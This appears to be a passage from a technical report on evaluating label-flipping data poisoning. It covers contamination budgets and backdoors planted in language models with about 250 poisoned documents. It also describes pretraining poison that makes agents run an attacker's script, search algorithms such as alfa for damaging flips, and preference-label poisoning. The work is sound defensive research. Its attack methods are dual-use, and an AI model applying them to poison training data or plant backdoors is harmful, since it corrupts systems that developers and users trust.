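In a two-class training set, randomly flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, and flipping more than half makes most of them false. If the attacker flips every label, the data perfectly follow the opposite rule, and nothing in them reveals the tampering. A defence can then succeed only with information from elsewhere, such as a few hundred messages that the company's own staff have labelled.

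In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested budgets of up to 100% on classifiers that learn continuously from network traffic. They call 40% a mild attack. One undefended learner, a decision tree, had 94.2% accuracy both with no labels flipped and with 40% flipped, and 5.8% with all of them flipped. These scores, and the reported precision and recall, match those of a classifier that gives every item the same label. The tree therefore probably seemed robust at 40% only because it kept choosing the more common class.

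The best defended learner had 90.6% accuracy with every label flipped, but only 11.2% with none flipped and 15.3% with 40% flipped. This is probably because the defence trains on each batch of data together with a copy corrupted by the same kind of attack. If there are two classes and every label is already flipped, flipping them again restores the correct labels, but doing the same to clean data adds false ones. The high accuracy at the largest budget is therefore not evidence of security, and the learner would be useless in ordinary operation.

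Using a budget near one half therefore requires explaining why the attacker would control so many labels and what trustworthy information the defender would still have. For example, a company might buy nearly all its labels from one contractor but check a small sample itself.

### Why 250 documents were enough for one backdoor

So far the budget has been a share of the training set, but for some backdoors the number of poisoned examples matters more. In the largest experiment on this, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

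Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and ran every combination three times.

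Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

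The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training, but the attack did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the effect stayed about the same.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference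 to the attack's success.

An attacker could probably place far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models. This share is more than 1,000 times larger than the one that was enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters.

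The number of poisoned documents matters here because clean data almost never contains the trigger. Ordinary text therefore doesn't show the model what should follow the trigger phrase, and adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. False labels on ordinary messages, by contrast, are offset by correct labels on similar messages. Fifty flipped labels produce a tie on a message with 100 copies, but if the company collects 100 times as much data, the same 50 are outnumbered by 9,950 correct labels and have almost no effect.

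We therefore can't infer from the figure of 250 how many label flips would raise a spam filter's test error. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote whole documents and chose a trigger absent from the clean data, and someone who only flips labels can do neither. Label flips alone can plant some backdoors, but one such attack required flipping about 3% of the labels.

### Limits on the constant count

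Work from 2026 shows that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies with the model, the clean data and the behaviour the attacker wants. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) defines a reliable backdoor as one with at least 90% attack success and little variation between runs. Achieving this took 23 poisoned examples in a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in a model with 7 billion.

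More clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of those four digits, the network labelled 9.8% of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set.

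A plausible explanation is that the network could at first associate the label 7 with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, because every example of those shapes had that label. The clean images ruled that out and left the patch as the only sign of a 7. In an experiment with language models, Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary however much clean data they added. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to describe such an attack, so a test should use about as much clean data of each kind as the deployed system would.

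In another of their experiments, the poisoned examples trained a language model to answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, attack success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. A real attacker with a large budget would use only part of it, so a simulated attacker who always uses the whole budget can make a defence look safer at large budgets than it is.

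In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined two questions that Souly and colleagues did not test: whether backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product, and whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They trained models to run commands on a user's computer and planted a backdoor that made the models download and run an attacker's script. The poison was 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens, and all later training used clean data.

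After that training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, an ordinary-looking file path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on only 10.5%. Some attacks still succeeded when the poison was 0.0005% of the training set, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% with about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as those documents contained.

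### Plotting the curve and marking the budget

Large budgets are worth testing because defenders may underestimate the attacker. A company that expects 4 hostile annotators may have 20, and the quantum classifier's results show how quickly damage can appear beyond the last tested point. A stress test at 20% can reveal where a defence fails, even if nobody expects an attack of that size.

Small budgets are the better guide to choosing a defence for everyday use. Abad and colleagues found that many defences reduce clean accuracy even when there is no attack. A company facing an attacker who can contaminate 1% of the data may therefore lose more from a defence built to withstand 20% than from the attack itself. Some attacks still do harm at small budgets. Under their more realistic conditions, Chen and colleagues found that several backdoors still worked well on image and text data, though results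 varied much more between datasets.

Whether a contamination budget is realistic also depends on the size of the system. In a federated system of 20 organisations, an attacker who compromises one organisation controls 5% of the clients. With 300,000 phones, the attacker would have to compromise 15,000 devices to control the same share, so a 5% budget can be a realistic test of the first system but a stress test of the second.

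An evaluator can serve both purposes by plotting the whole security curve and marking the budget the attacker could realistically reach. For the company with 200 annotators, triple labelling and random assignment, the curve might run from zero to 15%, with most points below 5%. The evaluator would mark 1% as the expected budget, state the assumptions behind it (4 hostile annotators and a 5% rate of honest mistakes), and add a second mark at 5% for 20 hostile annotators. A reader who thinks 20 more likely than 4 can then read the error at the second mark without a new experiment.

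## Finding the most damaging label flips against an undefended classifier

An attacker who can flip 50 of 1,000 labels must choose which 50, and most choices do little harm. An evaluator who simulates the attacker faces the same problem. This problem is easiest to study on an undefended learner, which trains with no protection against tampered data.

### A training run inside the search

The attacker chooses labels, the learner trains on them, and only then does the damage appear. Xiao and colleagues therefore write the attack as two nested problems. Let y be the correct labels, z the labels after the attack, and L the contamination budget:

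choose z to maximise the error of f_z on correctly labelled data,
where f_z is the classifier that the learner produces from z,
and z differs from y in at most L places

The attacker solves the outer problem, and the learner solves the inner one by fitting z as well as possible. To find out how much damage a set of flips does, the attacker has to solve the inner problem by training a classifier with those labels flipped.

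The attacker also cannot measure error on future data, so Xiao and colleagues instead use the loss on the training examples under their original labels, plus the usual penalty on large weights. They assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the whole training set, because they want to know how bad the damage can get.

### Twenty points and four flips

In this example, the training set is the numbers 1 to 20, with 1 to 10 labelled negative and 11 to 20 labelled positive. The learner classifies everything below a threshold as negative and everything above it as positive, choosing the threshold that makes the fewest training mistakes. With clean labels, it chooses 10.5 and makes no mistakes. The attacker may flip four labels, or 20%. The table gives the error on the same 20 points with their correct labels.

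| Flipped points | Threshold chosen | Training mistakes | Error on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 15, 19 | 10.5 | 4 | 0% |
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 14.5 | 0 | 20% |
| 14, 15, 16, 17 | 17.5 | 3 | 35% |
| 15, 16, 17, 18 | 10.5 or 18.5 | 4 for either | 0% or 40% |

The scattered flips have no effect, because every other threshold makes at least five mistakes. Flipping the labels of points 11 to 14 makes a threshold of 14.5 fit perfectly, so the learner gets exactly those four points wrong.

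Flipping the labels of points 15 to 18 can do twice as much harm. A threshold of 18.5 agrees with the four false labels but disagrees with the four true ones at 11 to 14, so it ties with 10.5 at four mistakes. If the learner breaks the tie by choosing 18.5, it gets eight points wrong, four of which the attacker never touched. No four flips can do more harm, since the best-fitting threshold can differ from the true one on at most twice as many points as the attacker flips (the 2η argument). An attacker who can't rely on how the learner breaks ties can flip 14 to 17 instead and cause a 35% error rate.

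Of the 4,845 ways to choose four points out of twenty, only 10 reach 35% without a tie, so choosing at random would find one about once in 500 attempts.

Choosing flips one at a time also fails to find the most damaging set. Suppose ties always go to the threshold nearest 10.5. The only single flips that move the threshold are 10 and 11, so an attacker who always takes the most harmful next flip might start with 11. The most harmful flips after that are 12, 13 and 14, and the attack ends at 20%. Flipping 17 first would have looked useless, because it helps the attacker only if 14, 15 and 16 are flipped too.

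### Too many combinations to check

A computer can try all 4,845 combinations in a moment, but the number grows very quickly with the size of the training set. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe trying to find the best 20 flips among 300 training examples by checking every combination, of which there are more than 7×10³⁰. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. At a billion training runs per second, the search would have taken about 200 trillion years.

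Finding the most damaging set of label flips is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every large instance in a manageable time, and researchers are unlikely to find one. Attackers and evaluators therefore use heuristics, which look for damaging sets of flips but may miss the most damaging one.

### Random, nearest and farthest

The heuristics that need the least computation are fixed rules. One flips labels at random. Another flips the labels of the examples nearest to the clean classifier's decision boundary, like a careless labeller who gets the hard cases wrong. A third starts with the examples farthest from the boundary, like a malicious labeller who gives wrong answers to easy cases.

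On the twenty points, nearest-first flips the labels of points 9 to 12. Thresholds of 8.5 and 12.5 then tie, and each gives an error of 10%. Farthest-first flips the labels of points 1, 2, 19 and 20, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

An SVM responds differently because its loss grows with a misclassified message's distance from the boundary. Flipping the label of a legitimate message adds a loss of 4 if the message scores −3, but 10 if it scores −9. The threshold learner would count one mistake in each case. Flipping the labels of distant messages can therefore have a much stronger effect on an SVM.

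### Four searches for better flips

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training labels can subvert an SVM. The 2012 paper added a search called alfa, short for adversarial label flip attack. In 2015 Xiao and colleagues revised both attacks and proposed two more.

**alfa** looks for labels that the original classifier fits very badly and the retrained classifier fits well. It minimises

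(loss of the new classifier on z) − (loss of the original classifier on z)

The search begins by training an SVM on the clean data and recording its loss on each example with the true label and with the opposite one. Each example then gets a number q between 0 (keep the label) and 1 (flip it), and the q values can sum to at most L. The search alternates between choosing the q values that minimise the difference above and training a new SVM on a data set that includes each example twice, once with its true label, weighted 1−q, and once with the opposite label, weighted q. When the q values stop changing, it flips the labels of the L examples with the largest q.

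In the first round there is no retrained classifier, so alfa picks the examples whose false labels have the highest loss under the original classifier. These are nearly the same examples that farthest-first picks. Later rounds revise the selection according to which false labels the learner can fit. In the 2012 experiments the search usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds and took about 3 seconds on 300 examples.

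**alfa-cr** (for continuous relaxation) lets labels take values between the two classes, so the attacker can calculate how the loss on the original labels would change if each training label moved slightly. It moves all the labels a small step in the direction that increases this loss, then retrains the SVM. At regular intervals it converts the result back to real labels by flipping those that have moved farthest, one at the first conversion, two at the second, and so on up to L. The calculation assumes that the SVM changes smoothly and that the same examples stay on its margin, which is only approximately true between steps.

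**alfa-tilt** generates many candidate sets and keeps the one that turns the boundary through the largest angle. The angle stands in for test error, on the assumption that the data are spread evenly. To build a candidate, the search gives each example a score

v = α/C − 0.1s − 0.1r

and flips the L examples with the lowest scores. Here s measures how safely the clean classifier gets the example right, and r measures the same for a random boundary, which the search draws afresh for each candidate. The term α/C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the example already pulls on the clean boundary. The rule thus prefers examples that the clean classifier finds easy, and the random boundary makes each candidate push in a different direction. Anyone reimplementing the attack should note that the printed formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would select the smallest tilt. The stated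 aim requires minimising it.

**Correlated clusters** grows several sets of flips side by side. It starts with random single flips and tries random additions to each, retraining the classifier every time and counting its mistakes on the original labels. It then makes the best change it has found, adds the resulting set to the collection and discards the worst one. If a set exceeds the budget of L flips, the search undoes one of them. Each new set takes about L rounds of training, so a budget of 100 flips means about 100 rounds per step.

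| Attack | Retraining on tampered labels during the search |
|---|---|
| Random | none |
| Nearest-first, farthest-first | none, after one run on clean labels |
| alfa | once per round, on weighted copies |
| alfa-cr | after every small step |
| alfa-tilt | once per candidate set |
| Correlated clusters | for every change it tries |

For their comparisons on synthetic data, Xiao and colleagues kept the best of ten random draws, so their random attack is somewhat stronger than a single draw.

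### What the attacks did to support vector machines

The 2012 paper drew 100 training points from two simple patterns, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a curved boundary. It attacked linear SVMs, which can draw only straight boundaries, and SVMs that can draw curved ones using a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that shrinks with distance. With 20 labels flipped, the test errors were as follows.

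| Pattern and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest | Farthest | alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

A test with random flips alone would have made the linear SVM on the straight pattern look almost immune. On the curved pattern with the RBF kernel, even farthest-first caused less than a third as much error as alfa.

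The 2015 experiments again flipped 20 labels, now 10% of the 200 training points. In the worst case shown, correlated clusters raised the error of an RBF machine on the curved pattern from 2.5% to 21.75%. The ranking of the other searches depended on the data. Both alfa-cr and alfa-tilt beat alfa on the straight pattern but not on the curved one.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the attacks on five public data sets, using 500 training and 500 test examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four searches brought the error close to 50%, while the simple rules hardly reached 30%. The threshold learner's limit of 40% at this budget does not apply here, because an SVM minimises its loss rather than its number of mistakes and these SVMs already made errors on clean data. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall and by far the slowest. On two of the data sets, alfa and alfa-tilt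 did similar damage in much less time.

Simple rules sometimes needed fewer flips than alfa against a linear SVM. For ten data sets, Xiao and colleagues reported in 2012 what share of the labels each attack had to flip to reach 50% error, which is no better than guessing when the classes are equally common. They wrote that alfa needed the fewest flips for both kinds of SVM. In their table, this is true for the RBF kernel on all ten data sets, but not for the linear SVM. For the linear SVM with 200 training examples, farthest-first needed fewer flips than alfa on four data sets and the same number on a fifth. On a sixth, a set of DNA sequences, random flips needed the fewest (42.5%, against 44.2% for alfa).

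The 2015 results show the same pattern, with farthest-first doing fairly well against linear SVMs and poorly against RBF ones. The shape of the loss may explain this. A distant flip strongly affects the whole boundary of a linear SVM. With an RBF kernel, an example mainly influences its own neighbourhood, so a distant flip may bend only a remote part of the boundary.

Farthest-first could also push the error above 50%, but a two-class classifier that is wrong 60% of the time becomes right 60% of the time if the defender reverses its answers. An evaluator who ranks attacks by error alone would therefore overrate attacks that push the error past 50%.

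These percentages also depend on training set size. Between 100 and 300 examples, the share of flips needed to reach 50% error stayed roughly constant for the linear SVM but rose for the RBF SVM. On a data set of forest types, alfa needed to flip 1.4% of the labels with 100 examples, 2.2% with 200 and 3.9% with 300. A result from a few hundred examples is therefore a poor guide to the budget an attacker would need against a training set of a hundred thousand.

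### Bounded kernels did not help

An RBF kernel is bounded, meaning that the similarity between two examples never exceeds a fixed value. Earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels because they limit how far a small change in the training data can shift the classifier. With such a kernel, an attacker gains less from moving a training example arbitrarily far away.

Xiao and colleagues found that this protection did not carry over to label flips. Their attacker changes no features, so limiting extreme feature values does not hinder the attack. They suggest that a non-linear kernel may even make the classifier more vulnerable, because a few well-placed flips can shift a flexible boundary more easily than a straight one. The results in the 2012 table are mostly consistent with this. Across ten data sets and three training sizes, alfa needed fewer flips against the RBF SVM than against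 the linear one in 29 of 30 comparisons. However, the samples were small, and the two kinds of SVM differ in more than whether their kernel is bounded.

### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Evaluators still use these attacks more than a decade after the SVM experiments. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, included alfa and alfa-tilt among their tests. They also proposed a search that flips labels among the examples with the most influence on the SVM's boundary. This is close to the opposite of alfa-tilt, which favours examples that do not yet influence the boundary at all.

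Bal and colleagues argue that mislabelled points far from the boundary are easy to spot and that SVMs tolerate outliers. Yet one of their test sets, made of two interlocking crescents, has false labels on points farther from a linear classifier's boundary. With 25% of the labels flipped in this way, the accuracy of an ordinary SVM with an RBF kernel fell from 96.8% to 71.7%. Neither a preference for near points nor one for far points can be right for every learner. On the twenty points, the most damaging flips lie at a middle distance from the boundary.

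The same paper attacked RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They chose influential reviews using the model's gradients, which measure how its loss responds to small changes. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 90.3%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 77.2%. This is far less damage than label flips did to the SVMs. The model may be more robust, or the search may have missed much worse flips, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

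A different approach avoids the inner training problem by attacking one training step at a time. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, developed it for logistic regression. In the two-class case, an example with features x and label y (0 or 1) contributes

(p − y)x

to the gradient, where p is the classifier's current probability for class 1. Flipping y from 0 to 1 changes this contribution by −x, whatever the attacker does to the other labels. Within a single step the effects of flips simply add up. The attacker can score each flip by how far it turns the step away from the honest direction and then take the highest scores. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice within the budget turns that step further.

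The proof does not extend to all of training. As with the threshold learner, the best next move is not necessarily part of the best overall plan, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the search for globally optimal flips to future work. In their image experiments, the chosen flips generally did more damage than random ones at the same budget. They did not compare their attack with alfa.

Their budget of 5% per round is also larger than 5% of a fixed training set, because the attacker sees the current model in every round and can choose new labels to flip each time. The damage also depends on how many labels the attacker can choose from. An attacker who can reach half the examples and flip a tenth of them changes 5% of the labels, as does one who controls 5% and flips them all. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wider access was often more damaging at the same total, because it offers more harmful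 flips to choose from.

Two papers from 2026 use the same additive property against language models. Developers often train these models on pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer a person preferred, and a flip reverses that label. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that, for the training method it studies, each flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount that does not depend on the model's parameters. An attacker aiming for a particular target model therefore does not have to retrain while searching for flips. The attacker only needs flips whose fixed changes cancel the gradient at the target, because a zero gradient leaves the parameters unchanged.

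*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) searches greedily for label flips that produce a target change. At each step, it picks the flip most closely aligned with the change still needed and subtracts that flip's effect, stopping when the remainder is small or the budget is used up. If the budget is too small to reach the full target, it tries intermediate targets. The method finds flips for a given target quickly, but someone has to choose that target, and a different one might do more harm within the same budget.

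Graph neural networks classify items partly by their links to other items. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still calls label poisoning of these networks "underexplored". Searches for damaging label flips against them use gradients or a simplified stand-in for the network.

### Every attack found is a lower bound

Let D(L) be the error under the most damaging set of at most L flips. The attacker could choose any set that an evaluator finds, so the error from that set is at most D(L). A measured error of 22% therefore means that the worst case is at least 22%. On the twenty points, the one-at-a-time search would give 20%, while the true worst case without ties is 35%.

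Running several searches and keeping the highest error at each budget brings the estimate closer to D(L). The reversals in the SVM experiments are a reason to include the simple rules, which take almost no compute. But even when the searches agree, they may not have found the worst case, because they may all miss the same damaging flips.

Only an exact method can establish which label flips do the most damage, and such methods have so far worked on small problems. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) replaces the inner training problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. This turns the two nested problems into one, which standard optimisation software can solve exactly. The method covers SVMs and, through a mathematical equivalence, extremely wide neural networks. Most of the two-class experiments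 used 20 labelled examples. On a well-known social network of karate club members, the researchers found that a single flip could reduce a graph neural network's accuracy by 50%.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) say in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that the method becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labels. They give a much faster exact method for some special cases, but it finds the fewest flips that change the answer on one test item. An attacker who wants a high overall error needs one set of flips that makes many answers wrong, and the smallest set that changes the answer on one item may have no effect on another.

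An evaluator can still check a heuristic against exact solutions on small datasets. If alfa reaches 30% error on 20 examples where the true worst case is 45%, its results on 1,000 examples are probably unreliable estimates of the worst case. A close match on 20 examples is encouraging, but the gap may widen as the number of possible combinations of flips grows.

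## Attacking a fixed classifier and attacking a known defence

The searches described so far all targeted an undefended learner. When there is a defence between the labels and the classifier, the evaluator has to decide how far the search should take that defence into account. The same defence can look perfect or mediocre depending on this decision.

### Three ways to choose the flips

A fixed-classifier test takes the least computation. The evaluator trains one classifier on clean labels, holds it constant and uses its scores to choose which labels to flip. Nearest-first, farthest-first and the first round of alfa all work this way. The evaluator then trains the defended learner on the flipped labels and measures its error.

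A fixed classifier can't show how the flips will affect training. On the twenty points, with the threshold held at 10.5, each flipped label adds exactly one mistake, so all 4,845 sets of four flips look equally harmful. After retraining, however, the error ranges from 0% to 40% depending on the set. Keeping the classifier fixed makes sense for evasion attacks, which happen after training, but poisoning happens before training is finished.

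In a transfer test, the evaluator searches for flips by retraining the undefended learner, as correlated clusters does, and then tries the best set on the defended learner. In an adaptive test, every trial in the search runs the whole defended procedure, from the data filter to the final classifier. This usually takes more computation, because each trial runs the defence as well as the training.

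Let Z be the collection of all labellings that differ from the correct labels in at most L places. Write U(z) for the classifier that the undefended learner produces from the labels z, D(z) for the one that the defended learner produces, and err for the error on correctly labelled data. The transfer test reports

T = err(D(z\*)), where z\* is the labelling in Z that maximises err(U(z))

and the adaptive test reports

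A = the maximum of err(D(z)) over all z in Z

The labelling z\* is itself a member of Z, so the adaptive search has already considered it. Therefore

T ≤ A

for every defence and every data set. The two tests must use the same budget, and the adaptive search must be exact. The same argument covers the fixed-classifier test, whose flips also belong to Z.

When the adaptive search is heuristic, transferred flips can do more damage than the flips it finds, which means the search has missed something. The evaluator can correct for this with almost no extra work by adding the transferred flips to the candidates and reporting the worst result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences against evasion, includes verifying that adaptive attacks perform better than any others.

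### A filter on the twenty points

Suppose the defender of the twenty points has a rough boundary at 10.5 that the attacker cannot influence, perhaps because staff drew it from a few examples they had checked themselves. A filter drops any training label that contradicts this boundary and lies more than 4 away from it. It drops a negative label at 15, which is 4.5 away on the wrong side, but keeps one at 14, which is 3.5 away. The learner then picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the remaining labels.

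Against the undefended learner, flipping the labels of points 15 to 18 could cause an error of 40%. The filter drops all four flipped labels, and the other sixteen are correct, so the learner returns to 10.5 and the error is 0%. Someone who tested only this attack would conclude that the defence had removed the threat completely.

Flipping points 11 to 14 does only half as much harm to the undefended learner. But all four points lie within 4 of the boundary, so the filter keeps them. The learner chooses 14.5 and gets 20% of the points wrong, as it would without a defence.

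The table gives the results of exact searches at each budget. Ties go to the threshold nearest 10.5, so the undefended figure for four flips is 35% and not 40%.

| Flips allowed | Worst error, undefended learner | Transfer test: same flips, defended learner | Adaptive test: worst error, defended learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 35% | 0% | 20% |

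The transfer test's error falls from 15% to 0% when the attacker gains a third flip. Any such fall in a security curve shows that a stronger attack exists, so a reader could tell this from the column alone.

The adaptive test also shows that the filter helps. The filter cuts the worst-case error at four flips from 35% to 20%, and larger budgets would not raise it further. Every false label that survives the filter lies between 7 and 14, so the threshold stays between 6.5 and 14.5. The attacker needs only three flips, at 12, 13 and 14, to reach the 20% error.

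This filter is unusually easy to analyse because the attacker cannot move its boundary. Many real filters compute their boundaries from data the attacker has poisoned.

### Knowing the defence and seeing the data

The word "adaptive" has another meaning in learning theory, where an adaptive adversary sees the training sample before choosing what to corrupt. This report calls that adversary a sample-adaptive attacker. An oblivious attacker has to commit to a way of corrupting the data before the sample exists.

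An insider with access to the label database is sample-adaptive. A spammer is oblivious if they set up a thousand accounts to report half of all messages about invoices as legitimate, without knowing which messages will end up in the training set. Either attacker may or may not know which filter the mail service uses.

An attacker who sees the sample can have far more influence on a badly designed procedure than one who must act before the sample is drawn. Blanc and colleagues gave a toy example in 2022, in which an algorithm takes coin tosses as input and outputs "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a million fair tosses, it outputs "yes" about 1% of the time. An attacker who sees the tosses can produce a "yes" every time by changing at most 50 of them. An attacker who can only bias the coin slightly beforehand still gets a "yes" only about 1% of the time, because the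 exact count remains unpredictable.

A simple fix is for the algorithm to count the heads in a random 100,000 of the million tosses, drawn after the attacker has made the changes. The attacker still controls the total but no longer knows how many heads the sample will contain.

Blanc and colleagues conjectured that the same repair works for every algorithm and every standard kind of corruption. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved it. Take any algorithm that uses n examples. Collect a larger set of m examples, let the sample-adaptive attacker corrupt it, and run the algorithm on n examples drawn at random from the result. For any event the attacker might want to bring about, such as an error above 10%, the highest probability the attacker can achieve is then within ε of what an oblivious attacker could achieve against the original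 algorithm. A sufficient size is of the order of

m = n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴

where d is the number of forms in which the attacker can leave a single example. If the attacker can only flip labels in a two-class problem, each example keeps its label or gets the other one, so d is 2. The required size therefore does not depend on how many different messages could exist.

The proof compares a sample-adaptive attacker with an oblivious one that chooses at random what to commit to. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and the attacker may change half of them. A sample-adaptive attacker can change all the heads or all the tails, whichever are fewer, so that every toss is the same. No single biased coin gives all heads half the time and all tails the other half, but an oblivious attacker can get the same result by tossing a private coin first and then committing to "always heads" or "always tails". Blanc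 and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every sample-adaptive attack looks almost like such a random choice between commitments. A random choice can't do better than the best commitment in it, so the attacker gains almost nothing from seeing the data.

The sizes are far from practical. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. Some increase is unavoidable in general. Blanc and Valiant describe the task of estimating how many different items a source can produce, where an attacker who removes examples after seeing them forces the algorithm to use roughly the square of the number of examples it would otherwise need. Label flips may take fewer extra examples to neutralise than removals. Blanc and colleagues showed that statistical query algorithms, a broad class that uses the data only through estimated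 averages, need no modification because they behave in much the same way against both kinds of attacker.

Subsampling doesn't make a weak learner strong either. The attacker who produced a tie on the message x\* flipped each copy's label with probability one half, which doesn't require seeing the sample, so the error floor for a 5% budget is still 10%.

The theorem shows that, once the learner subsamples, an attacker who has not seen the data can do almost as much harm as one who has. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding the data set adds little robustness. This makes it more reasonable for an evaluator to let the simulated attacker see the whole training set, though the assumption may still be pessimistic on a small data set. The theorem has no bearing on whether to hide the defence, because in both definitions the attacker picks the corruption that works best against the particular algorithm,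 and so knows the defence in full.

### Is full knowledge too generous to the attacker?

An attacker who knows every detail of a filter may seem unrealistic, since a real spammer does not have Google's source code. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the possibility that evasion defences that fail against an attacker with full knowledge might still work against a weaker one. It compares nine defences against attackers of varying strength who cannot see inside the model. Testing a defence against a weaker attacker is fair if the security claim specifies that attacker. But the attackers in this comparison still adapt to the defence, so it does not justify a test in which the attacker ignores the defence.

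Attackers can often work out details of a defence that they have not been told. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests an attacker who knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, finds inputs that fool it, and uses them against the real system. Carlini and Wagner report breaking all the detectors they studied, both in this setting and with full knowledge of the defence.

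An attacker who flips labels can do the same with their own copy of the filter, even if it is inexact. In the twenty-point example, suppose the attacker thinks the filter's cut-off is 3 when it is 4. The attacker would flip points 11 to 13, and the defended learner would still have an error of 15%, compared with 20% if the attacker had perfect knowledge.

Attacking a known defence can also be quick. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that was recorded keystroke by keystroke. The attackers broke the defence two and a half hours after first looking at the code, which they describe as typical. They were specialists who had the code, and an attack on training data would take longer because each trial means retraining. Even so, a team that has spent months building a defence can usually spare a few days to try to break it.

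The other reply is that a test result should still be useful if the defence's design leaks. A company may use the same filter for years, and an attacker needs to find only one way past it. Nobody can say how likely the design is to leak in that time, whether through a former employee, a published paper or patient probing. If the evaluator assumes that the attacker knows the full design, the measured weakness remains relevant after a leak. A result that depends on secrecy may suddenly become worthless, and only the attacker's circle will know.

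The attacker need not know everything. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might try to keep secret, including the model's weights, its training data and its random choices. They argue that in a convincing test the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. They also object to artificial limits on computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, but succeeds equally often, they would not call the first defence more robust.

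An evaluator who believes that details of the defence will stay secret can report two curves, one for an attacker with full knowledge and one for a weaker attacker whose knowledge is listed item by item. The gap between the curves shows how much of the protection depends on that secrecy.

### Randomness drawn after the attack

An attacker cannot know the outcome of a random draw that has not happened yet. A defence that makes its random choices after the labels arrive therefore does not rely on anyone to keep those choices secret. Blanc and Valiant draw their subsample this way.

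Let r stand for the random choices and D(z, r) for the resulting classifier. An attacker who has to commit first can cause an average error of at most

the maximum over z of [the average of err(D(z, r)) over r]

while an attacker who sees the draw in advance can cause

the average over r of [the maximum of err(D(z, r)) over z]

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because an attacker who sees r can always ignore it.

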